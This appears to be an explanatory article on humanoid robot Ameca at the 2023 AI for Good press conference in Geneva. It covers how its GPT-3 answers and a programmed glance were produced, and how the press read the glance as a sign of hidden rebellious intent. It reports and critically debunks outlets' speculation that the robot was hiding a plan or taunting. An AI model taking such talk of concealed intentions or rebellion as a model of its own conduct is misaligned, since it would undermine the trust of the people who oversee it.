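# Will Jackson and Ameca at the 2023 AI for Good robot press conference

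## What happened at the Geneva press conference, and what did Ameca say?

Ameca is a humanoid robot with a human-like face, designed mainly for talking with people. Engineered Arts, a company in Falmouth, England, unveiled it in December 2021. On 7 July 2023, Ameca and eight other humanoid robots took questions from reporters in Geneva, at what the organisers billed as the world's first press conference of its kind. The last questioner asked whether Ameca would rebel against its maker, Will Jackson, who was sitting next to it. Ameca's eyes moved to one side, and it answered that Jackson had been kind to it. Video of the exchange spread worldwide.

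### The hosts, the maker and the machine

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for information and communication technologies, held the event. It was founded in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union. Its work includes coordinating the radio spectrum, helping to assign satellite orbits and setting technical standards, according to the advisory that announced the press conference (ITU, 2023). Since 2017 it has also organised AI for Good, a summit on finding uses of AI that advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims in the UN's 2030 Agenda. The 2023 summit lasted two days and drew more than 3,000 visitors, according to ITU News' *Working together for a better AI future*. UN News' *Meet the robots who are making the world a better place* lists 51 robots among the guests, nine of them humanoid.

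Jackson founded Engineered Arts in 2004. While working on exhibitions for London's Science Museum in the 1990s, he had seen that a museum could use something that could explain the same idea all day, entertainingly and without stage fright. The company's first humanoid, RoboThespian, was a performer. Ameca also has its roots in performance, though Engineered Arts presents it chiefly as a platform for developing AI. It has grey rubber skin, a deliberately genderless face, microphones, and cameras in its eyes. The full-size version can gesture with its arms but cannot walk. *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people* (Taylor, 2023) quotes Jackson as saying that in Geneva the company used the desktop version, which is only the head and shoulders.

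According to Jackson, Ameca's words came from GPT-3, a large language model made by OpenAI. A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what is likely to come next. Given a question, it calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A talking robot also needs software to turn speech into text for the model and a synthetic voice to read out the reply. *NewsGPT* (2023) describes a system that connects a GPT model to another social robot, Pepper, so that it can converse and act as a news reporter. The researchers graded its answers on eight criteria, including relevance and fluency.

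The wording of a question affects these models' answers, sometimes strongly. The models also produce a reply to whatever text reaches them, even half a sentence.

### The format

ITU scheduled the one-hour press conference for noon in a basement room at the Geneva conference centre and admitted only accredited reporters, in person or online. It also invited them to meet the robots and their developers two days earlier.

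The line-up changed between the April advisory and the press conference. The advisory named Ameca, Sophia, Grace, Desdemona, Ai-Da, Nadine, Geminoid, Beonmi and 4NE-1. A group photograph in Millard (2023), *AI robots tell UN conference they could run the world*, shows a robot called Mika, which was not on that list, and its caption mentions neither Beonmi nor 4NE-1. The organisers also gave inconsistent counts of the robots. The United Nations' shot list for broadcasters, *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023), quotes the moderator, Chris Cartwright, introducing "eight, sorry, nine, actually, we have an extra one". AI for Good (2023) gave the number as eight in its report on the summit, but the figure in nearly all the coverage is nine.

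Each robot sat or stood with its makers. The Associated Press reported in The Independent's *Robots take questions at Geneva press conference* that staff asked reporters to speak slowly and clearly, and told them that any delay before an answer would be caused by the internet connection. ITU later called the questions and answers "spontaneous, unscripted", though the Associated Press noted that the organisers had not specified how much of the answers people had written in advance.

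Cartwright told the room that the point was to "showcase the capabilities, and perhaps the limitations" of current robotics. One of the robots interrupted him between "capabilities" and "limitations," saying, "I'm sorry. I don't understand."

That interruption is in Slashdot's *Nine AI-Powered Humanoid Robots Hold Press Conference at UN Summit*, which includes a transcript of the 40-minute recording. The transcript is the best guide to who answered what, because the news agencies each quoted only a few replies and Reuters put them in a different order. Ameca answered six of the eleven main questions in the transcript.

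| Question, in order | Who asked | Which robots answered |
|---|---|---|
| Could robots be better leaders in government? | Not identified | Sophia |
| Should people be excited or scared? | Reuters | Ameca |
| How can people go on trusting machines? | Al Jazeera | Ameca |
| How do we know you will not lie? | Al Jazeera | Ameca |
| What would you do about poverty and inequality? | A Spanish news agency | Sophia, Ameca, Grace |
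| Will your existence destroy jobs? | A reporter from Qatar | Nadine, Grace |
| Should there be global regulation? | Agence France-Presse | Desdemona, Ai-Da |
| What do you feel when you paint or perform? | An Italian reporter | Desdemona, Ai-Da |
| What would you change if you were a journalist? | A reporter from China | Sophia |
| When will your big moment come? | Reuters | Ameca, Sophia, Nadine, Desdemona, Ai-Da, Grace |
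| Do you intend to rebel? | A reporter from Qatar | Ameca |

### Sophia on leadership

The first question was whether robots might govern better than people, given the "numerous disastrous decisions" of human leaders. It went to Sophia, a Hanson Robotics robot and innovation ambassador for the UN Development Programme. Sophia answered that robots could lead "with a greater level of efficiency and effectiveness" than people because they lacked the biases and emotions that cloud human decisions.

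David Hanson, the company's chief executive, disagreed immediately. He pointed out that all of Sophia's data came from humans, so it would also contain their biases. He then asked whether people and AI might make the best decisions by cooperating. Sophia now replied that the two together could "create an effective synergy".

Sophia's answer changed less than many outlets suggested when they treated this as a robot backing down. In the same reply, Sophia described AI as a source of "unbiased data", the claim Hanson had just disputed. Both answers also followed the lead of the question. John Breeden, who watched online and wrote Nextgov's *What AI-powered robots have to say about their future with humanity* (2023), attributed the first answer to the reporter's phrasing, because a question so critical of human leaders invites a reply in favour of robot leaders. Breeden did not say the same of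 Hanson's question, but the explanation fits at least as well there, since Hanson had supplied the conclusion that Sophia then gave.

### Ameca on fear, trust and lying

Reuters then asked whether people should be excited or scared by the rise of humanoid robots. "That's a difficult question," Ameca answered. It said the answer depended on how people used the robots and for what purpose, and that "we should be cautious, but also excited". The UN's summary for broadcasters presents this reply as the answer to a question about why humans should trust robots. That appears to be an editing error, since Slashdot and Nextgov both place the reply after the question about excitement and fear.

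The Al Jazeera reporter then asked about trust. When the reporter began by saying that AI was becoming more powerful and sophisticated, Ameca interrupted to agree that it was "becoming more advanced every day". The reporter thanked it and started again, asking how people could continue to trust the machines if AI might one day "develop agendas of its own". "Trust is earned. Not given," Ameca replied, adding that it was important to build trust through transparency.

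The reporter pressed: "But do we know that you're not going to lie to us?"

"No one can ever know that for sure," Ameca answered. "But I can promise to always be honest and truthful with you."

Breeden admired the answer on trust as well reasoned. The answer on lying is odder because Ameca first conceded that nobody could check the promise it then made, so the promise gave listeners nothing to rely on.

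Accounts differ on who asked Ameca about lying. The Blaze's *AI robots at UN press conference* (2023) attributes the question to Ameca's creator, meaning Jackson. The transcript, in which Jackson never speaks, attributes it to Al Jazeera, as a follow-up to the question on trust. PC Gamer's *Bizarroland UN press stunt sees AI robots lined up*, which points readers to the moment in the video, also says a reporter asked it, and failed to suppress a laugh at the reply. The questioner was almost certainly the reporter. The Blaze's mistake is understandable, because several other makers did question their own robots that day. PC Gamer wrongly presents the question about lying as a follow-up to the one about rebellion, which came at the very end.

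Sophia and Ameca gave similar answers to the question about poverty and inequality. Sophia recommended education, job training and infrastructure, then stopped mid-sentence and stood blinking. Ameca took over and recommended education, which it said would give people the "resources they need in order to succeed", nearly the same phrase Sophia had used before it froze.

### Jobs and regulation: answers that were not Ameca's

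Ameca gave no answer about jobs or regulation, which is easy to miss in the coverage. The Reuters report published in The Korea Times as *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans* (2023) opens with robots in general promising that they "would not steal humans' jobs or rebel against us". The part about jobs is based on Grace's answer and the part about rebelling on Ameca's.

Grace is a healthcare robot from the AI company SingularityNET, dressed in a blue nurse's uniform. When the reporter from Qatar asked whether the robots would "destroy millions of jobs", Grace answered that it would work alongside humans and "will not be replacing any existing jobs". Ben Goertzel, who leads the Grace project, asked whether it was sure, and Grace replied, "Yes. I am sure."

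Nadine, a robot made in the likeness of the researcher Nadia Thalmann, gave a different answer to the same question. Cartwright had first put the question to Nadine, which responded by introducing Thalmann. When Thalmann repeated it, Nadine began "No, I don't sing, but I can help with jobs", evidently because it had misheard a word. Nadine then said that AI could create new jobs "while also replacing some existing ones", so the panel as a whole did not promise to leave human jobs alone. Nadine's forecast is more defensible than Grace's, and neither Reuters nor the Associated Press quoted it.

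Agence France-Presse asked whether there should be global rules for the robots' capabilities, even if those rules limited their potential. Desdemona, the purple-haired singer of a group called the Jam Galaxy Band, opposed them. "I don't believe in limitations. Only opportunities," it said, to what Reuters described as nervous laughter. Ai-Da, a robot artist whose body derives from Engineered Arts' RoboThespian, supported regulation. It cited "prominent voices" calling for some forms of AI to be regulated, and named one, Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google that May and warned against scaling AI up further before scientists knew whether they could control it.

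Breeden combined separate answers in writing that most of the robots seemed to agree on the need for caution, transparency and even regulation. Ameca used the word "transparency" in reply to a question about trust. Only Desdemona and Ai-Da were asked about regulation, and they disagreed.

The same two robots then gave different answers about feelings. Asked about performing, Desdemona spoke of "plugging into a power source beyond this world". Ai-Da said that it was not conscious and had no feelings as humans do, but added that it was "glad" it could not suffer, which is hard to reconcile with having no feelings. Nobody asked Ameca this question either, though in its last answer of the day it described itself as "very happy".

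### Thousands of robots

Ameca's forecast about its own future came late in the session. Reuters asked when it expected its "big moment": would it soon "hit the mainstream", with lots of robots like it on the planet? The idiom defeated it. "As for hitting you, don't worry, I'm a friendly robot," it replied. "No hitting involved." It went on to "as for luck", perhaps a mishearing of "lots", and stopped. ITU News used the friendly-robot line to open its article on the summit, leaving out the name of the robot and the breakdown that followed. (Slashdot's transcriber has Ameca slowly lowering an arm at this point, which is hard to square with a head-and-shoulders model. Reuters, like Jackson, described a bust.)

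Cartwright tried Sophia and Nadine and then came back to Ameca, which did better. Ameca said its great moment would be when people realised that robots like it could improve human lives. It added, "I believe it's only a matter of time before we see thousands of robots ...". In the recording, this answers a reporter who had just asked whether there would soon be "lots of you on the planet", though "thousands" was Ameca's word. Out of context, the remark can read as an announcement.

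### The rebellion question

The reporter from Qatar needed four attempts to ask the last question because Ameca responded to each fragment as though it were complete. When the reporter began, "Ameca, in the future, are you", Ameca replied, "What do you mean?" The reporter repeated "in the future" more firmly and got as far as the word "rebel" before Ameca asked, "What kind of future are you talking about?" When the reporter offered to rephrase, Ameca said, "Hi there. How can I help you?"

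The whole question got through on the fourth attempt, when the reporter asked whether, in the future, Ameca was "intending to conduct a rebellion or to rebel against your boss, your creator." *AI robot says it's currently 'happy' when asked if they will rebel* (Reid, 2023) gives the same wording and describes Jackson looking quickly at the robot. Before Ameca spoke, its pale blue eyes glanced to one side, a movement Jackson later described as a programmed look up and to the left.

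Ameca replied, "I'm not sure why you would think that ..."

The Associated Press wrote that Ameca had dismissed the idea of a rebellion, and DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023) used the stronger phrase "completely dismissed". The reply does imply a dismissal, but it doesn't include the word "no". Ameca questioned the premise, then offered two reasons why a rebellion would be unlikely, which were that its maker was kind and that it was content. Listeners could hear this as reassurance or evasion, depending on which they expected.

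Viewers who saw only the final question and answer also missed how unsteady the surrounding conversation was. The poised reply was Ameca's fourth in a row to the same reporter, and the previous three had been responses to unfinished sentences. When Cartwright then began to wind up with "I think on that note", Ameca broke in again with "It's okay. No need to apologize", although nobody had apologised.

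## How were Ameca's answers and the glance produced?

Jackson confirmed that GPT-3 generated the words of Ameca's answer about rebellion and that Engineered Arts had programmed the robot to move its eyes while GPT-3 was working. Evidence for the rest of the process comes from the company's general descriptions of its robots and its notes on earlier demonstrations.

### From the microphone to the voice

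The reporter's question probably went through five steps.

1. Microphones picked up the reporter's voice, and speech-recognition software turned it into text. In Engineered Arts' *Have we cracked AI?*, which the company updated in July 2023, it names Whisper as its favourite program for this. Jackson did not say what the robot used in Geneva. The software also had to decide when the reporter had finished speaking. It evidently did this badly, since Ameca replied to three unfinished sentences before the whole question got through.
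2. The system combined the question with a persona prompt, a written description of the character that the language model is to play. Tangermann, in *They Put GPT-3 Into That Robot With Creepily Realistic Facial Expressions*, quotes the caption of an earlier company video, according to which the model received "a basic prompt describing Ameca". Jackson did not mention one for Geneva.
3. GPT-3 continued this text with a likely reply. Jackson confirmed this step and said that it took around two seconds.
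4. A speech synthesiser read the reply aloud. Evans (2023), in *ChatGPT Gives Humanoid Robot Ability to Speak in Multiple Languages*, reported that the company used Amazon's Polly voices for a demonstration that April. It may have used others in Geneva.
5. Motors moved the lips and the rest of the face. Ameca Desktop, the version used in Geneva, has 32 movable axes, according to the Engineered Arts manual, with 27 in the face and 5 in the neck. Jackson did not describe how the software controlled its mouth.

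Ameca's eyes contain cameras, and the company's standard settings make the robot find and track people's faces and try to make eye contact. To look away, it needs an instruction that overrides the tracking.

### Jackson's explanation of the glance

On 10 July, three days after the press conference, Jackson described that instruction in an email to Taylor, who was writing for Fortune. GPT-3 needed around two seconds to process a question and assemble an answer. People might think the robot had frozen or had not heard them during that pause, so Engineered Arts programmed it to "look up to the left and break eye contact". Jackson added that people often do this in conversation and would understand it as a sign that the robot was "thinking". But in Geneva the company had placed Ameca Desktop "at a low level", so the robot was still making eye contact as it looked up. Jackson thought this was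 probably why people saw side-eye. He also told Taylor that Ameca could not produce emotive responses such as a sarcastic eye-roll.

When a robot's eyes are level with a person's, an upward glance passes over the person's head. From lower down, the same glance can land on the face of someone above, and because it also goes sideways, it resembles a look from the corner of the eye. This explanation holds only if the program turned the eyes in a fixed direction. If it aimed them away from the face the robot was tracking, the robot's height would have made little difference.

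Ameca may have glanced towards Jackson, whom the question was about. The caption of a photograph in Nextgov puts Ameca on the left and Jackson beside it, so he was on the robot's own left if the photographer stood in front of them. That matches the direction given in the email if "left" there means the robot's left.

The organisers had blamed the internet connection for any pauses. In the caption that Tangermann quotes, the company attributed Ameca's pauses to processing the speech, generating the answer and turning it back into sound. The two explanations overlap, because GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers and each question had to travel there and back. But the connection cannot have been the whole cause, because the delay also depended on the model. Evans reported that the company's engineers found that GPT-4 took much longer than GPT-3 and made Ameca seem less responsive.

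Jackson's two seconds seem ordinary compared with later measurements. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reports that its virtual characters took an average of about 1.5 seconds to start answering after a question ended, even though their speech recognition and language model ran on a local computer. Jackson's figure covers only the language model, so Ameca probably took somewhat longer than two seconds to start answering.

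### Research on looking away

Roboticists were using gaze aversion, or looking away during conversation, well before they had language model delays to hide. Andrist, Tan and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested it on 30 people with Nao, a humanoid robot, in *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Humanlike Robots* (2014). Nao cannot move its eyes, so the researchers moved its head instead. Their software combined head turns that followed the person's face, small idle motions, and deliberate looks away modelled on human conversation.

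The participants saw the looks away as intentional, found the robot more thoughtful and interrupted it less. Bilge Mutlu, one of the researchers, told Science Update's *Robot Gaze Aversion* (2014) that a robot that looked away at the wrong moments did as badly as one that never looked away. The researchers had hoped that people would say more in reply to intimate questions, such as what they disliked about themselves, but Popular Science's *Robots Seem More Thoughtful If They Glance Away While They Talk* reported no difference.

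This supports Jackson's claim that people take such a look as a sign of thought. It also helps explain how the technique could give the wrong impression. A well-timed look away makes a robot's behaviour seem intentional, and the audience in Geneva had just heard someone ask whether the robot intended to rebel.

Maslych and colleagues have since tested ways to cover a language model's delay in virtual reality. They had 54 participants talk with nine characters, at delays of 1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds. During the delay, some characters only stood facing the participant, some had a loading icon and a processing sound, and others turned their heads, touched their chins and said something like "Hmm, let's see". At 4 and 6.5 seconds, the characters that gestured and spoke seemed quicker to respond than those that only stood there. The researchers found no such benefit at 1.5 seconds.

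In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (Gonzales, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2025), 24 people interviewed virtual job candidates who took 2, 4 or 8 seconds to answer. Participants rated how appropriate the response time was on a seven-point scale. Candidates who looked away and gestured, with an occasional "Hhm", averaged 5.83, against 4.04 for candidates who made only idle movements. Sixteen of the 24 participants liked this thinking behaviour best, and progress bars did much worse. But each rating covered a whole interview, so the result does not show the effect for two-second delays alone.

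*Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) describes the closest match for Ameca's delay, an experiment with 18 people in which the wait averaged about two seconds. A character that tapped its fingers, or folded its arms and looked around, scored 4.22 out of 5 for seeming alive. It scored 3.39 with a loading icon above its head and 3.67 with no signal. The difference between the gestures and no signal was not statistically significant.

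Engineered Arts therefore had a reasonable motive for programming the look, though at two seconds it may have been little better than keeping the robot still. None of the virtual-reality studies tested an eye movement on its own. Their participants were also having the conversation themselves, whereas most people who saw the glance were watching a clip of someone else's conversation.

### Was it a facial expression?

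Ameca can roll its eyes. In a video Engineered Arts released on 31 March 2023, the robot described the happiest and saddest days of its life, furrowed its brow, rolled its eyes and briefly squeezed them shut, according to Asia Business Daily's *Teased the Robot with "You Smell"... It Frowned and 'Exploded with Anger'*. When someone told it "You smell", it frowned and called the remark insulting. When told that this was only a test of its expressions, it moved its eyebrows as if in disbelief and replied, "I'm not convinced."

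That seems to conflict with the statement that Ameca cannot produce an emotive eye-roll. Taylor was paraphrasing Jackson, so it is unclear exactly what Jackson wrote. The video contradicts him if he meant that the robot cannot perform the movement, but not if he meant that no feeling lies behind its expressions.

Ameca's expressions came from a language model, though reports differ on which one. Business Insider's *An advanced humanoid robot says it can simulate dreams* (2023), which quotes Jackson on other points, reported that GPT-3 supplied suitable facial expressions along with Ameca's answers. Asia Business Daily credited ChatGPT. Neither outlet explained how this worked. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes one method, used with a robot called Furhat. The researchers' software marks the boundaries between phrases in a reply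 and prompts a language model to pick an expression for each from the robot's list, so the model can select an annoyed face the same way it selects words.

Another possible explanation for the glance is that GPT-3 selected a sceptical look to go with "I'm not sure why you would think that". Jackson's email does not rule this out, because he explained what Ameca could feel and what it did during the delay, but not how the software selected its expressions that day.

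The glance came before Ameca spoke, which favours Jackson's explanation. A movement that fills the delay starts before any of the reply exists, whereas a model needs at least part of the reply to match an expression to it. In the March video, by contrast, Ameca paused briefly and then delivered words and matching expression together, according to *这回,类人机器人阿美卡搭载GPT3输出情绪,表情更逼真了……* (Xu, 2023). A robot can also use both mechanisms, as the one in the turn-taking research does. It looks away along a random diagonal as soon as it starts to generate a response, and its chosen expressions come later, with the speech. The timing is still not conclusive, because Ameca's software could have started an expression after the text arrived but before the voice was ready.

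Nicholas Rossis' *When Ameca Met ChatGPT*, a blog post from April 2023, lists "looking up in thought" among Ameca's expressions. This is weak evidence that the upward look predates the press conference. Rossis does not mention what triggered it.

The best available test of Jackson's explanation is the unedited recording, which ITU released. Ameca answered five other main questions, and it replied to three fragments of the rebellion question shortly before the glance. If its eyes also moved up and to the same side before "What do you mean?" and before its answer on poverty, the movement had nothing to do with rebellion. If they moved that way only before the final answer, Jackson's explanation would be doubtful. A few missing glances would prove little, because the camera may have been pointed elsewhere or the program may have run only during longer delays. A log of the commands to the eye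 motors would be better evidence, if Engineered Arts kept one.

This test would be less useful on a robot running Tritium AI, Engineered Arts' current software. The company now advertises facial expressions that change in real time throughout a conversation and a face that stays "visibly present even when listening". *Understanding Tritium* lists expressions among the company's cloud services, alongside speech recognition and language models. If the face is already active while someone is asking a question, a look before the answer is weaker evidence of a simple movement to fill the delay.

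### Script, persona prompt or human operator

ITU described the session as "unscripted", but that does not establish how much people shaped the answers. A script gives a robot finished sentences to recite, while a persona prompt sets the character and leaves the sentences to the model. With telepresence, a human operator speaks and acts through the robot from elsewhere, possibly without any model.

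A team of writers at Hanson Robotics produces some of Sophia's responses, according to the company's website, which the Associated Press cited in a story carried by Newsday (2023). "Unscripted" is therefore a doubtful description of the whole panel.

The evidence suggests that Ameca's answers were not scripted. Jackson attributed the robot's words to GPT-3, and nobody would have written "No hitting involved" in reply to a question about when robots would enter the mainstream. The answer about rebellion is the most likely to have been prepared, because the company had titled an earlier video with GPT-3 *Will robots take over the world?* and knew the subject would come up. But there is no sign that anyone prepared that answer.

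A persona prompt is much more probable. GPT-3 can continue text in any voice, so it needed an instruction to answer as a robot, and Engineered Arts was then offering customers custom AI personalities. Its *Configuring Personas (Legacy)* describes how owners of robots from before February 2025 set these up by editing files. The contents of the Geneva prompt are unknown, but a line describing Ameca as friendly and contented would make the answer that reporters heard much more likely.

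Engineered Arts also had telepresence software, TinMan, which let a human talk through its robots. In *Have we cracked AI?*, the company tells people who have enjoyed a conversation with one of its robots that they may have been talking to a human, and that a human operator makes fewer mistakes and has a better personality. It also advertised Ameca Desktop to customers as a ["personal avatar"] they could control.

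Nothing indicates that an operator took over in Geneva, and Ameca's mistakes are good evidence against it. Ameca interrupted the reporter and misunderstood "hit the mainstream", which a person listening to the room would not have done. An operator could in theory have taken over for the final answer alone, but that would contradict Jackson's account that the robot looked away while GPT-3 assembled a sentence.

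### How the question shaped the answer

GPT-3's only input was text: the question, any persona prompt and perhaps some of the earlier conversation. A judgement in the question therefore made some answers more likely than others.

Breeden wrote in Nextgov that he had experimented with many AI systems and found most of them easy to nudge, because they try to give users what they seem to want. He blamed the reporter's phrasing for Sophia's answer on leadership, but considered the question to Ameca about excitement and fear much more neutral. Even so, when Ameca advised being "cautious, but also excited", it took the word "excited" from the reporter.

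In the rebellion exchange, the reporter asked about "your boss, your creator" and Ameca replied about "My creator". The reporter had supplied the noun, and Ameca only had to change "your" to "my", though out of context the phrase can sound like devotion or a sign of how the robot regards Jackson. The word "boss" may also have influenced the reply, since "I am very happy with my current situation" is something an employee might tell a recruiter.

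The wording of the question explains Ameca's vocabulary better than its position. Sophia agreed with the slant of the question it was asked, while Ameca resisted the suggestion that it might rebel. A plausible reason is that the question to Ameca was close to an accusation. People usually deny accusations of disloyalty, and language models learn from a lot of writing in which they do. The models also learn from stories in which robots rebel, so the same model might well have answered yes if a persona prompt had described a resentful machine.

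GPT-3 also could not remember how Jackson had treated the robot. He told Business Insider that October that it had "no long-term memory" and said, "Next time will be the first time." Unless someone had mentioned his kindness in the prompt, the model had no record to support the claim that Ameca's creator had been "nothing but kind".

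## How did the press report the exchange?

On Friday 7 July, the news agencies reported what Ameca said and mostly ignored its glance. The glance became the focus of coverage over the weekend, after the BBC posted a video of it. By the time Jackson explained it on Monday, several outlets had published jokes or suspicions about what the robot might be hiding.

### Friday: the robots as spokesmen

Reuters reported the nine robots' statements much as it might report a delegation's. Its reporter, Emma Farge, opened by saying what the robots "expected" to do and that they would not steal jobs or rebel. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran the story as "Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans". East Idaho News ran the same report with the stronger verb "promise" in its headline, "Robots promise they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans".

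The robots were in no position to promise anything. A hospital, not Grace, decides whether a machine replaces a nurse. NextDraft's newsletter item *Bot Feeders* made this point the same day by adding "That's according to … robots" after the good news about jobs and rebellion.

Farge left out Ameca's three replies to half-finished questions. Farge wrote that "many" of the robots had recent generative AI upgrades and that their answers had surprised even their inventors, but did not say which robots used a language model. Farge also described Ameca as answering with "its ice-blue eyes flashing with anger", so the habit of reading emotion into the robot's face began before the BBC's clip.

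In a bolder opening for Agence France-Presse, Millard wrote that the robots' message was that "they could eventually run the world better than humans", which goes further than Sophia's claim about efficient leadership. Millard also joined Sophia's two answers and left out Hanson's objection between them, so Sophia seems to suggest cooperating with humans unprompted. The report omits the rebellion question. DW emphasized reassurance, putting "Robots reassure humans" in its headline and not mentioning the glance.

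### The Associated Press rewrites its story

The Associated Press published two quite different accounts. The earlier one, which The Independent posted at 2.32 that afternoon, begins "Robots told reporters Friday they could be more efficient leaders than humans". The rewrite, which KSAT published as *UN tech agency rolls out human-looking robots for questions*, begins with the organisers, who had "assembled a group of robots that physically resembled humans".

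The agency made similar changes throughout the text. Robots that "sat or stood with their creators" in the early story were "seated and posed upright" in the rewrite, and they "vocalized strong statements" instead of telling reporters things. The rewrite no longer called Grace the world's most advanced humanoid healthcare robot. The agency also added its most important caveat, that organisers "didn't specify to what extent the answers were scripted or programmed by people".

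This was the most careful of the agency reports, but it left out Ameca completely. Readers learned that people might have written some of the answers, but they did not see Ameca's answer, which was soon widely discussed. The only example of scripting was Sophia, a robot from another company, so it tells us little about Ameca. Maruccia repeated the caveat in *A creepy collective of nine AI robots showcased at UN news conference*, on the technology site TechSpot, though the headline probably made a stronger impression.

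### The weekend: the glance becomes the story

On Saturday 8 July the BBC posted its clip on Twitter. The accompanying BBC News page, *AI robot asked 'will you rebel against humans'?*, has three sentences of text, none of which explains how a robot answers questions.

The BBC's headline also broadened the reporter's question to Ameca, from rebelling against "your boss, your creator" to rebelling against humans. Other outlets went further. Benzinga's *AI Robot Gives Strange Response* describes the question as whether Ameca would fight back against "the human race". The full headline of HotHardware's *Humanoid Robots Tell UN It's Time For An AI Revolution* adds that the robots vowed "Not To Kill Humans". Nobody in Slashdot's transcript asks any robot about killing. The closest question, put to Nadine and Grace, was whether the robots' existence would "destroy human beings", which the reporter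 immediately explained in terms of jobs.

On Sunday, headlines began to mention Ameca's glance. Business Insider's *An AI robot gave a side-eye and dodged the question* (2023) took its facts from Reuters but added its own interpretation of Ameca's expression. It called the response "snarky" and the glance "pointed", and asked whether a Freudian slip, an accidental remark that reveals a hidden thought, still counts if a robot makes it. The same day, Reid wrote in LADbible that Ameca had "appeared to roll its eyes".

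Much of the later coverage was copied from earlier reports. A photo caption in Business Insider's article misspells the robot's name as "Rmeca". Hot Air's *AI Robot press conference produces disturbing results* quotes a Yahoo News copy with the same misspelling, and its writer wondered whether the robot came in "a couple of variations". Benzinga credited Business Insider for the side-eye. International Business Times' *AI Robot Gives A Side-Eye, Snarky Response* credited Business Insider for Ameca's answer, although the article itself is milder than its headline and describes the robot as "dispelling fears". These articles are therefore not independent evidence that Ameca gave a suspicious look.

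Hot Air made the most elaborate case for a hidden motive. Its writer accepted that Engineered Arts had programmed the expression, but argued that the AI controlled when to use it and might have meant it as a taunt. A language model can select a robot's expression, but that doesn't mean the model has a plan that the expression reveals. The writer conceded that AI had not "reached that point", at least as far as anyone knew, after imagining Ameca looking for weapons to protect its power supply.

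In *Realistic Robot Awkwardly Dodges Question*, Tangermann wrote for the technology site Futurism that Ameca's expressions "may have given away its true intentions" and that we would probably never know what those were. Although the tone is joking, it is surprising that the article does not mention a language model, since Tangermann had covered an earlier demonstration in which Engineered Arts connected Ameca to GPT-3.

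The writers disagreed about what the face expressed. Farge saw anger, and Business Insider saw something "wry". Tangermann thought Ameca looked as if it were "squirming", while Hot Air suggested either disbelief or taunting. A clear expression would probably have produced more agreement, so the disagreement gives some support to Jackson's claim that the movement carried no emotion. The support is only modest because people misread human faces too.

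### Monday: Jackson's correction

Fortune published Taylor's article on its website at 7.01 a.m. New York time on Monday. The article reported Jackson's explanation that the look was a programmed cue to cover the response delay. It also identified GPT-3 as the source of Ameca's words, which the agencies had not done.

The correction also had flaws. Fortune's headline rightly denies that the robot side-eyed the question, but wrongly describes it as "a question about killing people". Soon after quoting Jackson's statement that language models have no intentions, Taylor reported Ameca's views on a "nightmare scenario" in which robots manipulate humans, without reminding readers that a language model had presumably produced those views too.

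Business Insider followed within hours with *No, that AI robot didn't side-eye a question* (2023). Going by the times on its Indian edition, this came 29 hours after the "snarky" article. The later article credited Fortune with the story and quoted a statement that Jackson had also emailed to Business Insider.

Business Insider's new article said that a video had gone viral and that the robot's creator called the whole thing a misunderstanding. It did not mention Sunday's article, whose headline had helped to spread that misunderstanding. The Indian edition's copy of Sunday's article still portrays the robot as snarky and has no correction attached.

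Business Insider also slightly misstated Jackson's explanation, writing that Ameca cannot express emotions such as sarcasm "because it's powered by OpenAI's GPT-3". GPT-3 can write sarcastic sentences, and Jackson's point was that no feeling lies behind them.

Business Insider and Fortune both relied on Jackson alone. Neither quoted an independent roboticist or described checking the full recording. Business Insider attributed the denial in its headline with "its creator says", while Fortune stated it as fact.

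| Report | Date in July 2023 | What it told readers about the glance | What it told readers about the source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farge, Reuters | 7 | Eyes "flashing with anger" | "Many" robots had generative AI upgrades |
| Millard, Agence France-Presse | 7 | Nothing | Ameca "combines AI" with a realistic head |
| The Independent, early Associated Press story | 7 | Nothing | The robots were "AI-enabled" |
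| KSAT, Associated Press rewrite | Undated | Nothing | Extent of scripting unclear |
| BBC News | 8 (Twitter post) | Video only | Nothing |
| Business Insider | 9 | "Side-eye" | "Several" robots used generative AI |
| Taylor, Fortune | 10 | A programmed look during the delay | GPT-3 |
| Business Insider | 10 | A programmed look during the delay | GPT-3 |

Slashdot and PC Gamer, in undated articles, also linked the robots' answers to large language models, but without singling out any one robot. Slashdot's editor asked whether machines that were "only synthesizing sentences" could be said to agree or disagree about regulation.

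Jackson's explanation did not reach everyone who later wrote about Ameca. On 13 July, a radio station's website published *AI ROBOT CLAIMS IT HAS NO PLANS TO REBEL AGAINST HUMANS* (Ballzer, 2023), which embeds the BBC's post from five days earlier. Ballzer thought that the look Ameca gave did not "build much confidence" and that its answer was exactly what a robot planning a rebellion would say.

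*The creepy, terrifying and troubling robot press conference* (Kohler, 2023), a column in Australia's The New Daily, came out the same day and also omits Jackson's explanation. The omission matters less here because the column never mentions the glance. Kohler worried about what would happen with an unkind creator if Ameca was content because its own was kind. Jackson's account of the eye movement doesn't address that worry, but his statement that language models have no intentions does, if he is right. The column doesn't include that statement.

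### Stunt or demonstration?

Kohler called the event a "media stunt" and complained that most of the robots looked like attractive women and were built mainly by men. Kohler thought reporters had overlooked this and concentrated on the robots' reassurances. Kohler suggested that governments should forbid robots to look human and perhaps require them to be green or purple. Kohler called Ameca "she", although its grey skin already partly met the proposed rule.

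PC Gamer also used the word "stunt" in its headline. Its writer found it unclear how scripted the session was and thought that blaming the internet connection for the delays felt like "smoke-and-mirrors". The writer attributed the sinister remarks to "word-mashing" by models that reflect our own science fiction, which is the best short explanation of the answers in any of the coverage. Knowing that the event was staged apparently didn't stop reporters from seeing minds in the robots. The PC Gamer writer described Ameca's face as "almost scornful" as the robot promised to be honest, and Kohler wrote that Sophia "thought carefully" before answering.

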